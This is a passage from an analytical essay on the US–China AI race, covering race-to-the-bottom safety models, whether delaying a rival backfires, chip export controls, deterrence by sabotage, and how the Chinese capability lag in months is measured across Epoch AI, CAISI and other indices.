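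The disagreement is therefore largely about how fast AI will become more useful. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) applies the same reasoning to chip exports. Delaying China for a few years could give the United States a permanent advantage if superintelligence is close, but if it is far away, the restrictions mostly reduce American chipmakers' sales. Brookings thought in February 2026 that AI progress had stalled, which looks wrong now that Mythos Preview has come out, two months after the article. The conditional argument still holds, although it concerns a delay of years rather than months.

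Ding's thesis is a much stronger objection to the hope of dominating a rival than to spending the extra months on safety or defence. A company that tests its model for three more months, or helps browser makers fix their software, may prevent serious harm even if the balance of power doesn't change.

The table gives rough estimates for each use. The lead needed for a decisive advantage is the least certain.

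| Use | Lead needed | Could one to three extra months matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing and repairs by the leading company | About two to nine months | Yes, if the company slows down and the delay lasts until it does |
| Making the risk of AI takeover very small | Probably many years | Very little without an international agreement |
| Preparing defences against a new hacking ability | A few months for well-run software, years for old equipment | Yes, if defenders are working quickly but haven't finished |
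| Decisive advantage through mass-produced weapons | Probably years | Unlikely |
| Decisive advantage through software during an intelligence explosion | Unknown, perhaps months | Possibly, if the rival can't steal the model or retaliate |
| Negotiating a pause that both sides can enforce | Roughly 2 to 12 months, depending on monitoring costs and the rival's compute | Yes, if the lead is just below what enforcement needs |
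| Setting international rules for AI | 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's preferred scenario | Only if the lead is already close to a year |
| National power through wide adoption | No fixed lead, since adoption takes years | Very little, unless AI is becoming more useful extremely fast |

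## Can delaying a rival backfire?

The gross delay from a restriction is how much later the rival would reach a given level of ability if it stuck to its old plans. The rival will probably change those plans. A country that loses access to foreign chips may make its own, skip safety tests or retaliate. The net delay is what remains after the rival has responded. Delay as defined in the opening section is net, because the rival's actual arrival date already reflects its response.

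### Would a clear leader be more careful?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that trade safety for speed in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that harms everyone. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *E* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *E* is the enmity between the teams.

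Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can win only if its safety level is more than Δ below the leader's.

1. If it does this, it wins with a safety level of about *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff.
2. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *E*)*s*.
3. The two payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/*E*. The leader can be that careful, and no more, without tempting the follower to undercut it.

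A wider gap therefore makes the leader safer. A team must give up one unit of capability to be completely safe. If that unit equaled 20 months of progress and enmity were at its maximum of 1, a leader seven months ahead would choose a safety level of 7/20, leaving a 65 percent chance of disaster. Delaying the follower by three months would cut that chance to 50 percent. But if complete safety meant giving up only six months of progress, the leader would already be fully safe and the delay would add nothing.

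The relevant gap is between the top two teams. If both are American, delaying a Chinese developer doesn't make the leader any more careful.

For a delay to make the leader safer, the leader also has to see the gap. In another version of the model, each team knows only its own capability, and less capable teams take more risks. A delay that the leader can't observe then makes the follower take more risks without making the leader more careful. Total risk stays the same only because, in this model, the more capable team always wins and only the winner's safety matters.

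### What if the follower can still win?

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race that the weaker side can still win. Its chance of winning depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the leader's odds. In the model, a lead of 0.5 gives the leader a 73 percent chance of victory when decisiveness is 2 and more than 99 percent when it is 10.

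They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up some safety increases the chance of winning by more. A delay of a few months changes the likely winner most when small leads are decisive, but rivals are then also most willing to give up safety to make up the lost time.

When rivals know each other's capability, the risk can rise or fall. Two states that discover they are close may both abandon precautions, while a state that discovers it is far behind may stop competing. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect outweighs the second only in races where a small lead nearly guarantees victory. Armstrong and colleagues had earlier modeled the extreme case, in which any lead guarantees victory, and concluded that more information generally increases the risk.

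A country that wrongly believes it is far behind may respond with a rapid build-up, as the United States did in response to Soviet missiles in the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was well ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. The case suggests that a country which feels behind will spend more, but it is weaker evidence that such a country will neglect safety.

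The risk in the model also rises when the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. That seems realistic for AI, since a follower could lose control of its own system even if it would not have finished first.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that a follower's willingness to take risks depends on how far behind it is and how hostile it is to the leader. A weak or only moderately hostile follower doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. A hostile follower that is fairly close will cut corners on safety to get ahead, and the shared risk falls if it draws level. A delay that moves a hostile rival from level to slightly behind could therefore raise the risk, while one that puts it out of contention would lower it.

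There is little experimental evidence on whether delaying a rival can backfire. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people playing an online race in pairs. Safe development moved a player forward one step per round. Unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff, but made a winner more likely to lose all their earnings.

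Neither preregistered hypothesis held up. In an exploratory analysis, when both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe next by 26 percent in one version (p = 0.048) and 21 percent in another (p = 0.113). This weakly supports the idea that falling behind makes people reckless. However, players could fall behind only by choosing Safe more often than their opponents, so nobody experienced a delay imposed from outside.

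The opponent's behaviour was a stronger predictor. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe rose by more than 80 percent if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. If a leader delays its rival while dropping its own precautions, the rival may drop its precautions too.

A three-month delay would probably leave China a capable rival, only a little further behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests that this is the most worrying situation if hostility is high. The leader could offset this risk by using the time to be more careful.

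### Would the rival build its own chips?

CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the export controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy Chinese products. The government had wanted this for decades, but companies preferred foreign products, which were generally better. Before the controls tightened, Chinese toolmakers had only about 10 to 15 percent of the domestic market for chipmaking equipment. Their share rose from 25 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025.

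One counterargument is that self-reliance was already Chinese policy. In 2014 and 2015 the government launched a programme to meet 70 percent of domestic chip demand by 2025, which has since received an estimated 150 billion dollars of public money. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) also describes how China kept Visa and Mastercard out of its domestic payments market for years while a local network caught up, which it did without any American restriction to provoke it.

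But the policy had persuaded few customers before 2022, and even in 2025 domestic chips met only about 30 percent of demand. The controls probably sped up the switch, though nobody has shown by how much. CSIS notes that the equipment gains probably come mostly from tools for older kinds of chips, which matter less for frontier AI. It also cites a forecast that domestic suppliers will have half of China's AI chip market in 2026, but their share would rise if foreign chips disappeared, even without any increase in domestic production.

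The United States has since approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to ten Chinese companies, but by mid-May 2026 Nvidia had sold none because the Chinese authorities would not allow the purchases. Brookings suggests that they had learned from the H20, a weaker chip that the United States permitted, banned in April 2025 and permitted again in July. Chinese developers want more American chips, so the refusal lengthens the delay for now, but it also gives China an industry that the United States has less power to disrupt.

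A rival's net loss of compute from export controls is the imports it loses minus the extra chips made domestically because of the controls. The table uses invented numbers for computing power. In each row, 100 is the supply the rival would have had without controls. The conversion to months assumes that effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

| Stage | Supply without controls | Domestic supply if controls hasten it | Delay | Delay if controls hasten nothing |
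|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80 imported, 20 domestic | 40 | 4.1 months | 7.1 months |
| Middle | 50 imported, 50 domestic | 90 | 0.5 months | 3.1 months |
| Late | 30 imported, 70 domestic | 110 | −0.4 months | 1.6 months |

If controls speed up the rival's domestic chip production, an early ban leaves the leader with less leverage later, when it would be valuable. A leader that waited until the middle stage could still cut the rival's supply in half, for a delay of 3.1 months instead of 0.5. However, the rival would have more compute in the meantime. If the rival would have replaced foreign chips just as quickly without the ban, banning them early doesn't reduce the leader's later leverage.

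Rivals can also replace chips with better methods. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points to DeepSeek's more efficient use of memory and its training on synthetic data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which those affected by controls spent more on research and filed more patents. More research is a sign of effort, but it doesn't show that these companies could supply the missing chips.

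### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argued that states could deter each other by threatening sabotage. A state would not try to gain sole control of superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to disable the project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, physical attacks.

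One objection is that the delays from sabotage are too short to deter anyone. On the same assumptions as the table, destroying half of a project's compute delays it by about three months, and destroying nine-tenths delays it by about ten. A government that expected permanent dominance might accept that risk. If its rival could delay it by three months every year, a three-year project would take four years, but the rival would have to keep attacking a target that was better defended each time.

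Supporters can reply that the target would also fear escalation. That makes the threat more frightening, but its deterrent effect then depends more on the risk of war than on the months of development lost.

A restriction can raise the risk of an attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that fear of a shifting balance of power could make states quick to attack in a crisis, even if the fear is unjustified. States are especially likely to misjudge the balance in AI because its capabilities are harder to count than missiles or aircraft.

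Rendall and colleagues also argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it. If they are right, trying to slow China down could give it a reason to hurry. Alibaba's announced roadmap to superintelligence suggests that at least one large Chinese company is already trying to build it, although a company's plan is not a national programme.

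Delays may also make cooperation harder. In 2023 China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that an unnamed developed country was maliciously obstructing other countries' technological development. Abiri writes that Beijing opposes any international framework that might contain its progress in AI. A domestic Chinese chip industry would also make an agreement harder to verify, because foreign sales records would no longer show how much compute China was adding.

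### Does dropping safeguards buy a lasting lead?

A leader can also try to widen the gap by weakening its own rules. Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it makes sense only if the extra speed produces a lasting lead, the rules slow developers down substantially, and the security gained from leading exceeds the new dangers.

Abiri points out that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. The United States had roughly ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China at the time. But Epoch AI's index shows the gap widening again later in 2025.

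The arithmetic of copying gives Abiri's conclusion better support. In Gan's calibration, moving the 5 percent of compute that goes to safety into capability research would speed up that research by about 5 percent. In the simple model where a follower six months behind relies mostly on copying, this permanent speedup would eventually lengthen the lead by about two days. If the follower copied nothing, the same speedup would add about 18 days to the lead every year.

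Legal rules could slow a developer more than losing 5 percent of its compute would, especially if they required long tests before release. But the developer could often continue its internal research while the tests ran. Abiri argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, though much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental law.

The rival may loosen its rules too. China's 2023 regulations for generative AI dropped a draft requirement for blanket licensing, a change Abiri links to competitive pressure. The regulations kept the security assessments and content rules, so the loosening was limited.

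### When is the net delay negative?

If a rival responds to a restriction in a way that recovers some of the lost time, the net delay is smaller than the gross delay. If the response recovers more time than the restriction took away, the net delay is negative, meaning the restriction sped the rival up.

A delay can backfire even if the rival's response is modest. Suppose a rival loses half its training compute, which would set it back 3.1 months if nothing else changed, and its government reacts by spending more. Its training compute then grows sixfold a year instead of fivefold, while its methods still improve threefold a year. It reaches a milestone that was one year away 2.1 months late, and one that was three years away only 0.6 months late. It reaches milestones that were more than about 46 months away earlier than it would have without the loss.

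A follower can quickly reverse a delay by skipping safety work. If it loses three months but skips a four-month safety test, it releases its system a month earlier than it would have without the delay.

Whether a restriction is worthwhile can therefore depend on when its benefits are needed. In the spending example, a leader that expects the critical period in two years still gains 1.4 months. If the critical period comes in five years, the rival is almost a month ahead of where it would have been without the restriction.

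## How far behind is the rival, and how is the lag measured?

The earlier calculations used a seven-month Chinese lag, but other estimates range from about two months to nine, sometimes for the same model. Much of that spread comes from which tests evaluators use and how they decide that two models are equally capable.

To read off a lag, an analyst takes three steps.

1. Put every model on one scale of ability and plot it by release date.
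2. Find the follower's best model.
3. Measure sideways from that model to the date when the leader first scored as high.

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, and Epoch AI scores it at 149.2 on its Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached 150.0 on 7 August 2025, so V4 Pro was 8.5 months behind. The capability gap is the difference in scores on a given date. When V4 Pro came out, the best American model was GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7, so the gap was 12.5 points.

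The lag then grows by one day every day until the follower releases something better.

### Putting models on one scale

Benchmarks differ in difficulty, and models released years apart rarely take the same ones. Item response theory, a method from exam design, deals with this by estimating the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), uses its simplest version. A model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

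1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*))).

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is one unit higher succeeds 73 percent of the time. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high ability.

CAISI then rescales the scores so that each 200-point increase triples a model's odds of solving a task. Its chart of American and Chinese progress uses 35 models and 16 benchmarks, and gives equal weight to five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

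The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the approach of Ho and colleagues, which treats a whole benchmark as a single question. Model *m* is expected to score

1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

on a benchmark, where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that took both tests. Only differences between *C* and *D* affect the fit, so Epoch AI is free to choose the zero point and the unit. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

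Both methods assume that ability is a single quantity. If a model is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking, its score depends on how many tests of each kind the evaluator includes.

### The published estimates

Epoch AI compares the best Chinese and American models on each day since 2023, and separately compares open-weight models with the frontier. CAISI has measured DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag, and DeepSeek has published its own estimate. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compares open-weight and closed models on hacking tasks. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026) reports an estimate by Mozilla and a later one by Epoch AI.

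| Who measured it, and for when | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to late 2025 | Best Chinese and best American | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | Best open-weight and best overall | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | 8 months |
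| DeepSeek, April 2026 | The same | 3 to 6 months |
| UK AISI, most of 2025 | Open-weight and closed, hacking only | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | The same | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight and the frontier | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI, autumn 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the two comparisons usually involve the same followers. But Alibaba has kept some of its best models closed, and American companies such as Meta have released open ones.

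The average lag since 2023 is a poor guide to the present because it includes the months before May 2024, when China had no model as good as GPT-4 and the lag reached 14 months. A similar day-by-day calculation using the scores Epoch AI published in September 2026 gives an average lag of about 6.3 months for January to August 2026, with a range of 4.4 to 9.4 months.

### Why eight points became four months

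Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed by an average of eight points, or four months, between January and May 2026. But the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year. At that speed, eight points should take

12 × 8 / 14 ≈ 6.9 months.

Most of the discrepancy comes from the rule for deciding when a model has caught up. Epoch AI repeatedly resamples its benchmark results and recalculates the index, which gives a range of plausible scores for each model. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of these recalculations, even if it scores lower in the rest. The eight-point gap doesn't allow for this uncertainty, because it compares the models' central scores.

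When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's central score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. The remaining difference of about a month is not very surprising, because the frontier rises in jumps and Epoch AI fitted the 14-point trend to a later edition of the scores.

Under the 5 percent rule, less precise measurement makes the follower look closer. If evaluators run fewer tests on a model, its range of plausible scores widens, so it can more easily count as level with a stronger one. Four months is roughly the shortest lag consistent with the data, but six months is the better central estimate.

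Epoch AI's earlier average lag of three months has the same problem, because the accompanying gap of about seven points would take six months to close even at 14 points a year.

Epoch AI used a different rule to compare China and the United States, counting scores within one point of each other as equal. Under this rule, V4 Pro is level with GPT-5, so its lag is counted only from October 2025, when GPT-5 Pro scored just over a point higher than V4 Pro. This reduces the lag from 8.5 months to 6.5. The seven-month Chinese average and the four-month open-weight average therefore differ in the rule used as well as in the models covered.

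### The frontier is a staircase

The leader's best score stays flat for months and then jumps when a new model comes out, so a tiny change in the follower's score can move it past one of the leader's earlier best scores and change its lag by months. The table uses Epoch AI's September 2026 scores. The fourth column gives the lag behind the first American model that scored at least as high, and the last column gives the lag behind a straight line through the American record-holders' scores.

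| Chinese model | Release in 2026 | Score | Lag behind the first American model to match it | Lag behind the trend line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January | 148.2 | 5.7 months | 7.3 months |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 31 March | 149.4 | 7.8 months | 8.3 months |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April | 150.9 | 4.6 months | 7.3 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.0 | 5.0 months | 7.6 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April | 149.2 | 8.5 months | 9.2 months |
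| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May | 153.6 | 5.2 months | 6.4 months |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.3 | 4.4 months | 5.1 months |

GLM-5.1 scored only 1.5 points more than Qwen 3.6 Plus, which Alibaba had released a week earlier. Yet the Chinese lag fell from eight months on 6 April to 4.6 months on 7 April, because the American record had stayed close to 150 from August to November 2025 and GLM-5.1 scored just high enough to pass it. Measured against the trend line, GLM-5.1 shortened the lag by only about a month.

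Epoch AI also revises old scores when it recalculates the index. In the spring 2026 edition, GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 points, slightly below GPT-5, which would have put GLM-5.1 eight months behind on its release date. The September edition raised its score by 0.9 points, which reduced the lag to 4.6 months even though neither model had changed.

The trend line avoids most of this, but it gives longer lags. The first American model to match a Chinese model's score has usually exceeded it, so the fourth column measures the lag from too late a date. The trend line instead estimates when a typical frontier model would have had exactly that score.

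The measured lag also depends on which Chinese model is used. CAISI described V4 Pro as the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. But Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released four days before V4 Pro, scored higher on Epoch AI's index and was only five months behind.

### How can a 3 percent gap be an eight-month lag?

News reports often give the gap as a percentage. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a new low of around 3 percent in October. Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7 percent on a public leaderboard.

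These figures can be correct even if the lag is many months. On an easy test, strong and weak models both score close to 100 percent. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and V4 Pro has 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 12.5 times as high (3^(460/200)). How much this raises the success rate depends on how hard the task is.

| V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance | Difference |
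|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 10 points |
| 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| 90% | 99% | 9 points |
| 97% | Almost 100% | 3 points |

CAISI's actual results follow this pattern. On three mathematics competitions, GPT-5.5 averaged 98 percent and V4 Pro 96 percent. On three harder tests, which covered hacking, software engineering and abstract reasoning, GPT-5.5 averaged 76 percent and V4 Pro 41 percent. CAISI places the two models about eight months apart, but an evaluator who used only the mathematics tests would find a gap of two percentage points.

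Percentages of an index score mean even less, because the zero point is arbitrary. In July 2026 Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on Epoch AI's index and the leader, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5, a difference of about 3 percent. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the difference would be 8 percent, though the lag in months would be the same.

A close score on a leaderboard based on votes, such as Chatbot Arena, doesn't show that two models are equally good at the hardest work, because most users ask questions that both models answer well. For example, if the leader has a rating of 1,500, a rival rated 2.7 percent lower is about 40 points behind. Under the standard Elo formula, which converts a rating difference into a chance of winning, voters would prefer the leader's answer 56 percent of the time.

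### Does the choice of tests decide the answer?

DeepSeek estimated its own lag at three to six months, but the benchmark results it published make the lag look shorter. CAISI points out that those results put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

CAISI's own results include evidence for both views. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, and each model won one of the two science tests by no more than two percentage points. But V4 Pro fell well short on three tests that DeepSeek had not reported.

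| Test | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 46% | 32% |
| Translating software into another programming language | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract visual puzzles | 63% | 46% |

V4 Pro was less than three months behind on the mathematics and science tests, but both models scored at least 90 percent on four of those five tests, which left little room for a difference. It was further behind on tasks that take many steps or that DeepSeek could not have prepared for. CAISI wrote the software test and has not published it, and the puzzles were also non-public. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, so it is less likely to have picked ones on which Chinese models do badly.

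Epoch AI warns that its figures may understate the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. A plausible reason is that their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. If so, public leaderboard rankings partly reflect how much each company has tuned its models to the benchmarks. However, private tests are hard for outsiders to check.

Before V4 Pro, the measured lag of Chinese models also depended on the test. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking narrowly beat the three-month-old GPT-5 on one mathematics competition when CAISI tested it in November 2025, which put it less than three months behind. On fixing real software bugs, it was more than five months behind, because it solved 56 percent of tasks while Claude Opus 4, released five and a half months earlier, solved 67 percent.

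The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* criticises CAISI's chart for showing a widening gap, since an index from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant gap. It also suggests that CAISI, as a government body, probably has a political agenda. The eight-month figure for V4 Pro holds up fairly well against this criticism, since Epoch AI's index independently puts the model just below GPT-5. The claim of a widening gap is weaker, because other Chinese models from the same month were closer to the frontier and Epoch AI's scores show the lag shrinking between April and July.

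The British and American institutes also seem to disagree about how far Chinese models lag in hacking. Clark reports that UK AISI found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 closest to Opus 4.6, a model 4.3 months older, on 70 narrow hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 was 6.9 months behind on Epoch AI's general index, so hacking looks like a relative strength. CAISI, the American institute, found hacking to be one of V4 Pro's weak points. The two institutes tested different models on different tasks. UK AISI also found a somewhat longer lag when models had to carry out a whole attack instead of a single step.

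### Testing budgets and error margins

A model that works on a problem for longer usually does better, so the measured lag depends on how much computation the evaluator allows. CAISI gave every model the same budget on each benchmark, measured in tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) and weighted by type. This compares models fairly under equal conditions, but a developer with plenty of chips might run its model for much longer. CAISI's scores on a well-known software benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', and CAISI names the token budget as one likely reason.

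Random error is a smaller problem for CAISI, whose margin of error for V4 Pro is 28 points either way. If the frontier took eight months to gain the 460 points between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, 28 points correspond to about two weeks. But that margin covers only the noise in the chosen tests, and using DeepSeek's preferred tests instead changed the estimated lag by about six months.

The margins of error on Epoch AI's index are wider. Kimi K3's 90 percent interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7. If the American scores were exact, K3 would be 7.1 months behind at the bottom of that interval and 2.8 months behind at the top.

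### Models that outsiders can't test

All these estimates use models that evaluators can access. Epoch AI notes that leading closed developers don't always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. For example, Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview does not appear in the September edition of the index. Chinese developers may also hold models back.

If both sides date their models from completion instead of release, the lag becomes

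public lag + leader's holding time − follower's holding time.

Suppose the public lag is five months. If the leader holds its model for three months before release and the follower holds its own for one, the real lag is seven months. If both hold their models for three months, the real lag is five months, the same as the public lag.

More careful testing before release can shorten a leader's apparent lead or lengthen a follower's apparent lag.

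### Kimi K3 and later readings

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and within a week people had reached very different conclusions about it. It took first place on Arena's coding leaderboard within hours, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world. It was 4.4 months behind on Epoch AI's index, in line with scaling01's estimate of four to five months.

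*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 "significantly below" the best American models at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI tested whether models could turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine into working attacks. The most serious outcome was running code of the model's choice on the target, which the strongest models achieved for 20 of the flaws on average and K3 never achieved. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

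The joint assessment doesn't convert this into months. Its overall hacking score for K3 also has a wide margin of error, because it comes from the Chrome test alone. K3 did complete the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, so it has some of the leaders' abilities but is much less reliable.

The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests to measure the models' full capabilities. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The gap between what a criminal could do with K3 and with the public version of an American model is therefore smaller than the gap in the test results.

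The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that K3 had fallen from third place to ninth on Artificial Analysis by mid-September. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released stronger models. A fall of six places is hard to convert into time, because one company can push a rival down several places by releasing several versions of the same model. On Epoch AI's index, K3's lag grew from 4.4 months at release to 5.9 months by the end of August, only because no higher-scoring Chinese model had appeared.

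In November, Tom's Hardware reported that the best Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 points, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. That is a gap of 28 percent, whereas China Daily had reported 3 percent just weeks earlier. The two figures may measure different things, so they don't show that Chinese models suddenly fell behind. Artificial Analysis had also just changed its method, adding tests on which Chinese models do worse, although newer American models had improved as well.

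Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 is easier to compare with earlier estimates and is close to the average for the first eight months of 2026. The nine-month figure in Tom's Hardware is a forecast of what could happen if American companies block distillation.

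## Have chip export controls slowed Chinese AI?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Four years later the best Chinese models were six to seven months behind, but some of that lag would probably exist without the controls. The controls delay Chinese AI only if they leave developers with fewer chips and the shortage makes their models arrive later. The evidence on chip supply is much better than the evidence on model delays.

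### Four years of changing rules

| Date | What Washington did | What Chinese companies could still get |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted Nvidia's best AI chips | The A800 and H800, which were nearly as good |
| October 2023 | Restricted the A800 and H800 | The weaker H20, from 2024 |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need | The H20, and fewer finished Huawei chips |
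| April to July 2025 | Stopped H20 sales, then allowed them again | Smuggled chips; Beijing restricted H20 imports after the ban ended |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Allowed sales of the much stronger H200 to approved buyers | Few H200s, because Beijing held them up |
| November 2026 | Restricted chips for foreign data centres that rent to Chinese companies | Domestic chips, and computing time rented inside the United States |

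The 2022 rule barely reduced supply. It covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, which is how fast chips exchange data. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) reports that American officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on a chip from 2017, because they thought Nvidia would need years to design a better one that complied. Instead, Nvidia slowed the connections on finished A100s by blowing tiny fuses in them, and sold them as A800s. It also lightly redesigned the H100 to make the H800.

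Over the next year, Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded 9 billion dollars, though some of those chips were not for AI. The legal chips were good enough that there was almost no large-scale smuggling. Former officials told CSIS that the government knew of the problem by December 2022, but it did not revise the rules until October 2023. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), the revised rules dropped the interconnect limit and added a limit on performance density, so that buyers could not get around the controls by combining many smaller chips. The revised rules took effect in November 2023, which is a better starting date for the case study than October 2022.

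The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions for selling it, including outside testing, a 25 percent tariff and a cap on Chinese sales at half the volume sold to American customers. Chinese customs agents then received orders to block it, according to the newsletter AI Central.

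Some chips later reached China. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that several big internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission. In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that shipments had stopped but gave no reason. A few days later, President Trump said he wanted China to have only "older chips", according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

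### How many chips can China make?

In *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire (2025) of the Council on Foreign Relations compares Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, with Nvidia. He estimates the total computing power of each company's chips by multiplying the number it is likely to make by the power of each chip. His generous scenario for Huawei assumes 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even in that scenario, Huawei's total would be 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. In his middle scenario, the figure starts below 3 percent and falls to 1 percent.

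Huawei's share falls because Nvidia is improving faster. Nvidia's best chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025, and the companies' published plans imply they will be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Huawei's plan for 2026 includes chips with less processing power than its existing 910C.

These percentages compare two companies, and they overstate the difference between two countries' AI developers because Chinese developers also use foreign chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China in 2024, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000.

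Huawei's output can grow even as it shrinks relative to Nvidia's. In the generous scenario, Huawei's chip production at least doubles each year. Suppose China had no other source of chips, and the compute in its largest training runs grew at the scenario's average rate (about 2.2-fold a year) instead of the fivefold rate used earlier. If methods still improved threefold a year, a milestone one year away would arrive about five months late, and one that was two years away about ten months late. That is close to the worst case for China, because it leaves out all imported, smuggled and rented chips.

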